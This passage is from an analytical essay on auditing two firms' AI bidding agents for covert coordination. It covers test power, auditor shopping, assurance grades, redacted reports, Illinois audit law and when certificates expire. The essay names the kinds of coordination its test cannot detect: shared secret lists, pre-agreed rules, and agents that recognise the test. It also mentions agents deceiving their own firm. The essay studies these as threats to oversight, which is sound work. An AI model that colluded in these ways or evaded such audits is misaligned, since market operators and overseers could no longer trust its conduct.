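A single figure for power can also mislead. Suppose half of the coordinating pairs use a hidden link, which the test detects 90 percent of the time, and half follow an agreed rule, which it detects only 5 percent of the time. After a pair passes, the chance that it is coordinating is 0.56 percent, and nine in ten of the coordinating pairs that pass are following an agreed rule. The report should therefore name each kind of coordination and give the test's power against it.

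This matters more when the auditor repeats the test. If each audit had an independent 60 percent chance of catching any coordinating pair, five passes in a row would lower the chance of coordination to about 0.013 percent. But a test could have the same average detection rate if it always caught some kinds of coordination and responded to the others as it does to honest pairs. The chance of coordination would then be 0.42 percent after one pass and the same after five.

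The operator also needs to know how many audits the firms commissioned. If the firms can commission three independent audits and show only the best result, a coordinating pair will get a pass 78 percent of the time, and that pass should lower the operator's estimate of the chance of coordination only to 0.79 percent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

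The auditor will rarely know c, but it can instead report the ratio (1 − power)/(1 − level), which is 0.42 here. A pass multiplies the odds of coordination by this ratio, and readers can apply it to their own starting odds. In an industry with a history of bid rigging, a reader who starts with a 30 percent probability of coordination should still put it at about 15 percent after a pass.

### A model finding

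The auditor could sign a finding like the one below, with invented details, about the two bidding agents. In it, "influence" means the change in B's probability of bidding high when A's private cost changes from low to high.

> The average squared influence of A's private cost on B's bid is below 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. The observed average was 0.005. The auditor drew 400 days at random, with replacement, from the 730 daily auctions between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2026. For each draw, the auditor ran both agents together four times, twice with a high cost for A and twice with a low one, making 1,600 runs. In each comparison, the auditor held fixed the demand forecast, the gas price, the auction rules, the published past bids and both agents' private notes. The auditor ran the agents on the firms' own systems with every connection in place, and had both agents' full logs but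 not the models' weights or training data. The finding assumes that the logs are complete, that the agents did not recognise the test, and that no run influenced another. It does not cover B's influence on A, shared secrets, rules that the agents agreed beforehand or learned in training, or auctions unlike those in the two-year period. It no longer applies once either firm changes its agent's model, instructions, tools or memory.

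The limit of 0.05 still allows A to control B's bid completely on one day in 20. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 27,000 runs.

The finding should come with a table of the test's power. The figures below assume that the test flags a pair when the observed average is above 0.041, which happens to honest coin-tossers 5 percent of the time. They also assume that B tosses a fair coin whenever it is not following A.

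| Kind of coordination | Chance that the test flags it |
|---|---|
| B follows A's private cost every day | Almost 100 percent |
| B follows it on one day in ten | 98 percent |
| B follows it on one day in twenty | 63 percent |
| B follows it on one day a year | 6 percent |
| A shared secret list, or a rule agreed beforehand | No higher than for honest agents |

An operator who reads the bottom two rows will know to keep a price cap.

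### Grades of assurance

Accountants already distinguish between two strengths of conclusion. For limited assurance, they do less work and state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are fair in all material respects. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but it is not a guarantee and does not correspond to a fixed probability.

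A conclusion such as "this test found nothing" fits limited assurance. The model finding is worded positively, but that alone doesn't make it reasonable assurance. Its 95 percent confidence accounts only for chance variation in which days the auditor sampled and how the agents bid. The auditor would also need good evidence that the logs are complete, and no confidence interval accounts for the risk that they aren't.

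Brundage and colleagues propose four grades for audits of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models.

| Grade | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Typically a few weeks, with use of the model and some internal information | Any intentional concealment |
| Moderate | Months, with partial access to systems, internal records and staff | Problems in areas it did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
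| High | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they considered the two highest grades not yet feasible. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more.

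These grades would need some changes for an audit of coordination. They describe confidence in conclusions about a single company, while the auction audit needs access to two rivals at once. A higher grade also depends mainly on the auditor's ability to detect deception by the company, but firm A might be fully open with the auditor while its agent deceives everyone, including firm A.

### Reporting what the reader cannot see

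The firms will not want the auditor to publish their costs and bidding methods. The operator should not want that either, because each firm could learn from a detailed report how its rival bids. The report will therefore need redactions, and readers need to know how much of the conclusion depends on the redacted material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful example, although it is not about coordination. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and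 could not discuss.

This disclosure tells readers how much they are taking on trust, but it doesn't let them check the conclusions. For example, METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic declined when the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked for the full text. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The chair, Byrne (2026), asked in a reply with the same title to see the report in confidence by 11 December. Confidential access might suit the auction too, because the operator could read material that the rival firms should not see.

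Other METR reports show how much the terms can vary. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes the much more reassuring statement that, except where noted, companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but an unredacted review can still rest on much less evidence than a heavily redacted one.

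An auditor should also be free to report that a conclusion lacks support without showing that it is false. METR (2026) did this in May, when it found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey.

### What the law asks auditors to find

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

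The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The audit report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the auditor's methods and the information they reviewed. The developer must publish a copy of the report and, as far as the need for secrecy allows, describe the nature of any redactions and the reasons for them.

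These audit duties do not require a finding about coordination between agents. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident. These include cyberattacks, extortion, theft and models that escape control, but the list does not mention price-fixing. An audit could still cover coordination indirectly, because a developer's framework must address the risk that models used inside the company circumvent oversight. If the framework includes measures against agents conspiring to do so, the auditor would check whether the developer follows them.

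The Act would not apply to the auction anyway, because firms A and B use AI agents but do not train frontier models. According to DLA Piper (2026), the comparable laws in California and New York are very similar but lack Illinois's audit provisions, so they do not require an auditor to make such a finding either. The Certificate of Independent Bid Determination does address coordination, but no auditor has to check what the firm certifies.

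### Whether a limited certificate helps

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that companies cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Evaluators with deep access can instead publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, which inform the public better than the company's word alone. Brundage and colleagues similarly consider even their lowest grade meaningful evidence compared with self-assessment.

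Critics worry that people will trust such findings too much. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has close social ties to the company, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Illinois's ban on financial interests would not remove the social ties, though auditors there must disclose conflicts of interest. Cotra, who helped write METR's investigation of the July incident, thinks talk of "verifying" is premature while companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra says evaluators should instead publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can form their own views and judge the evaluators too.

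A claim about two bidding agents can be much more precise than "the agents do not coordinate", so Cotra's objection has less force against the model finding than against that broader claim. The worry about trust remains, and it depends largely on what the operator does after the agents pass the audit.

Suppose the operator already has monitoring that stops 70 of every 100 coordinating pairs, and an audit independently catches 60 of every 100. If the operator uses both, 12 pairs get through. If it relies on the certificate and cancels the monitoring, 40 get through, compared with 30 if it had never ordered an audit. The operator would be worse off after replacing its monitoring even if every certificate were accurate. It seems best to issue limited certificates and state on the first page which safeguards they do not justify removing.

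### When a finding expires

A finding about two agents describes the versions the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when any condition fails.

A finding about several agents can stop applying quickly, because a change to any one of them is enough. If each firm updates its agent at random times, once every 30 days on average, a certificate for two agents lasts 15 days on average, and one for 20 agents lasts a day and a half.

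It is not obvious which changes to an agent should void its certificate. Idowu and colleagues discuss a developer that escapes a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", with 1 percent of a change to its parameters, and note that nobody has settled when a modified agent becomes a new one. A certificate should lapse after a change unless the firm shows that the change does not matter. This is the opposite of the default for a sanction, which should follow the agent through small changes unless the firm shows that it is really a different agent. The auditor could list some harmless changes in advance. Anthropic tried something similar when it argued that its risk assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

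Someone also has to notice the change. At Brundage and colleagues' moderate grade, auditors build a statistical signature of the model they examined and check that the company is deploying the same one. Sometimes the auditor does not get to examine the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, could not verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration. An agent that keeps notes changes a little every day even without an update, so its certificate needs an end date as well as a list of conditions.

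Writing the report takes time too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but it appeared on November 5, almost four months later. With one update a month, the bidding agents would usually change several times in that period, so a finding about them would be out of date before it was published. A certificate that needs 12 years of daily auctions would never be ready before the next update. The auditor could repeat the 1,600 re-runs after each update, as long as the firms keep their old logs and the new version can still read them.
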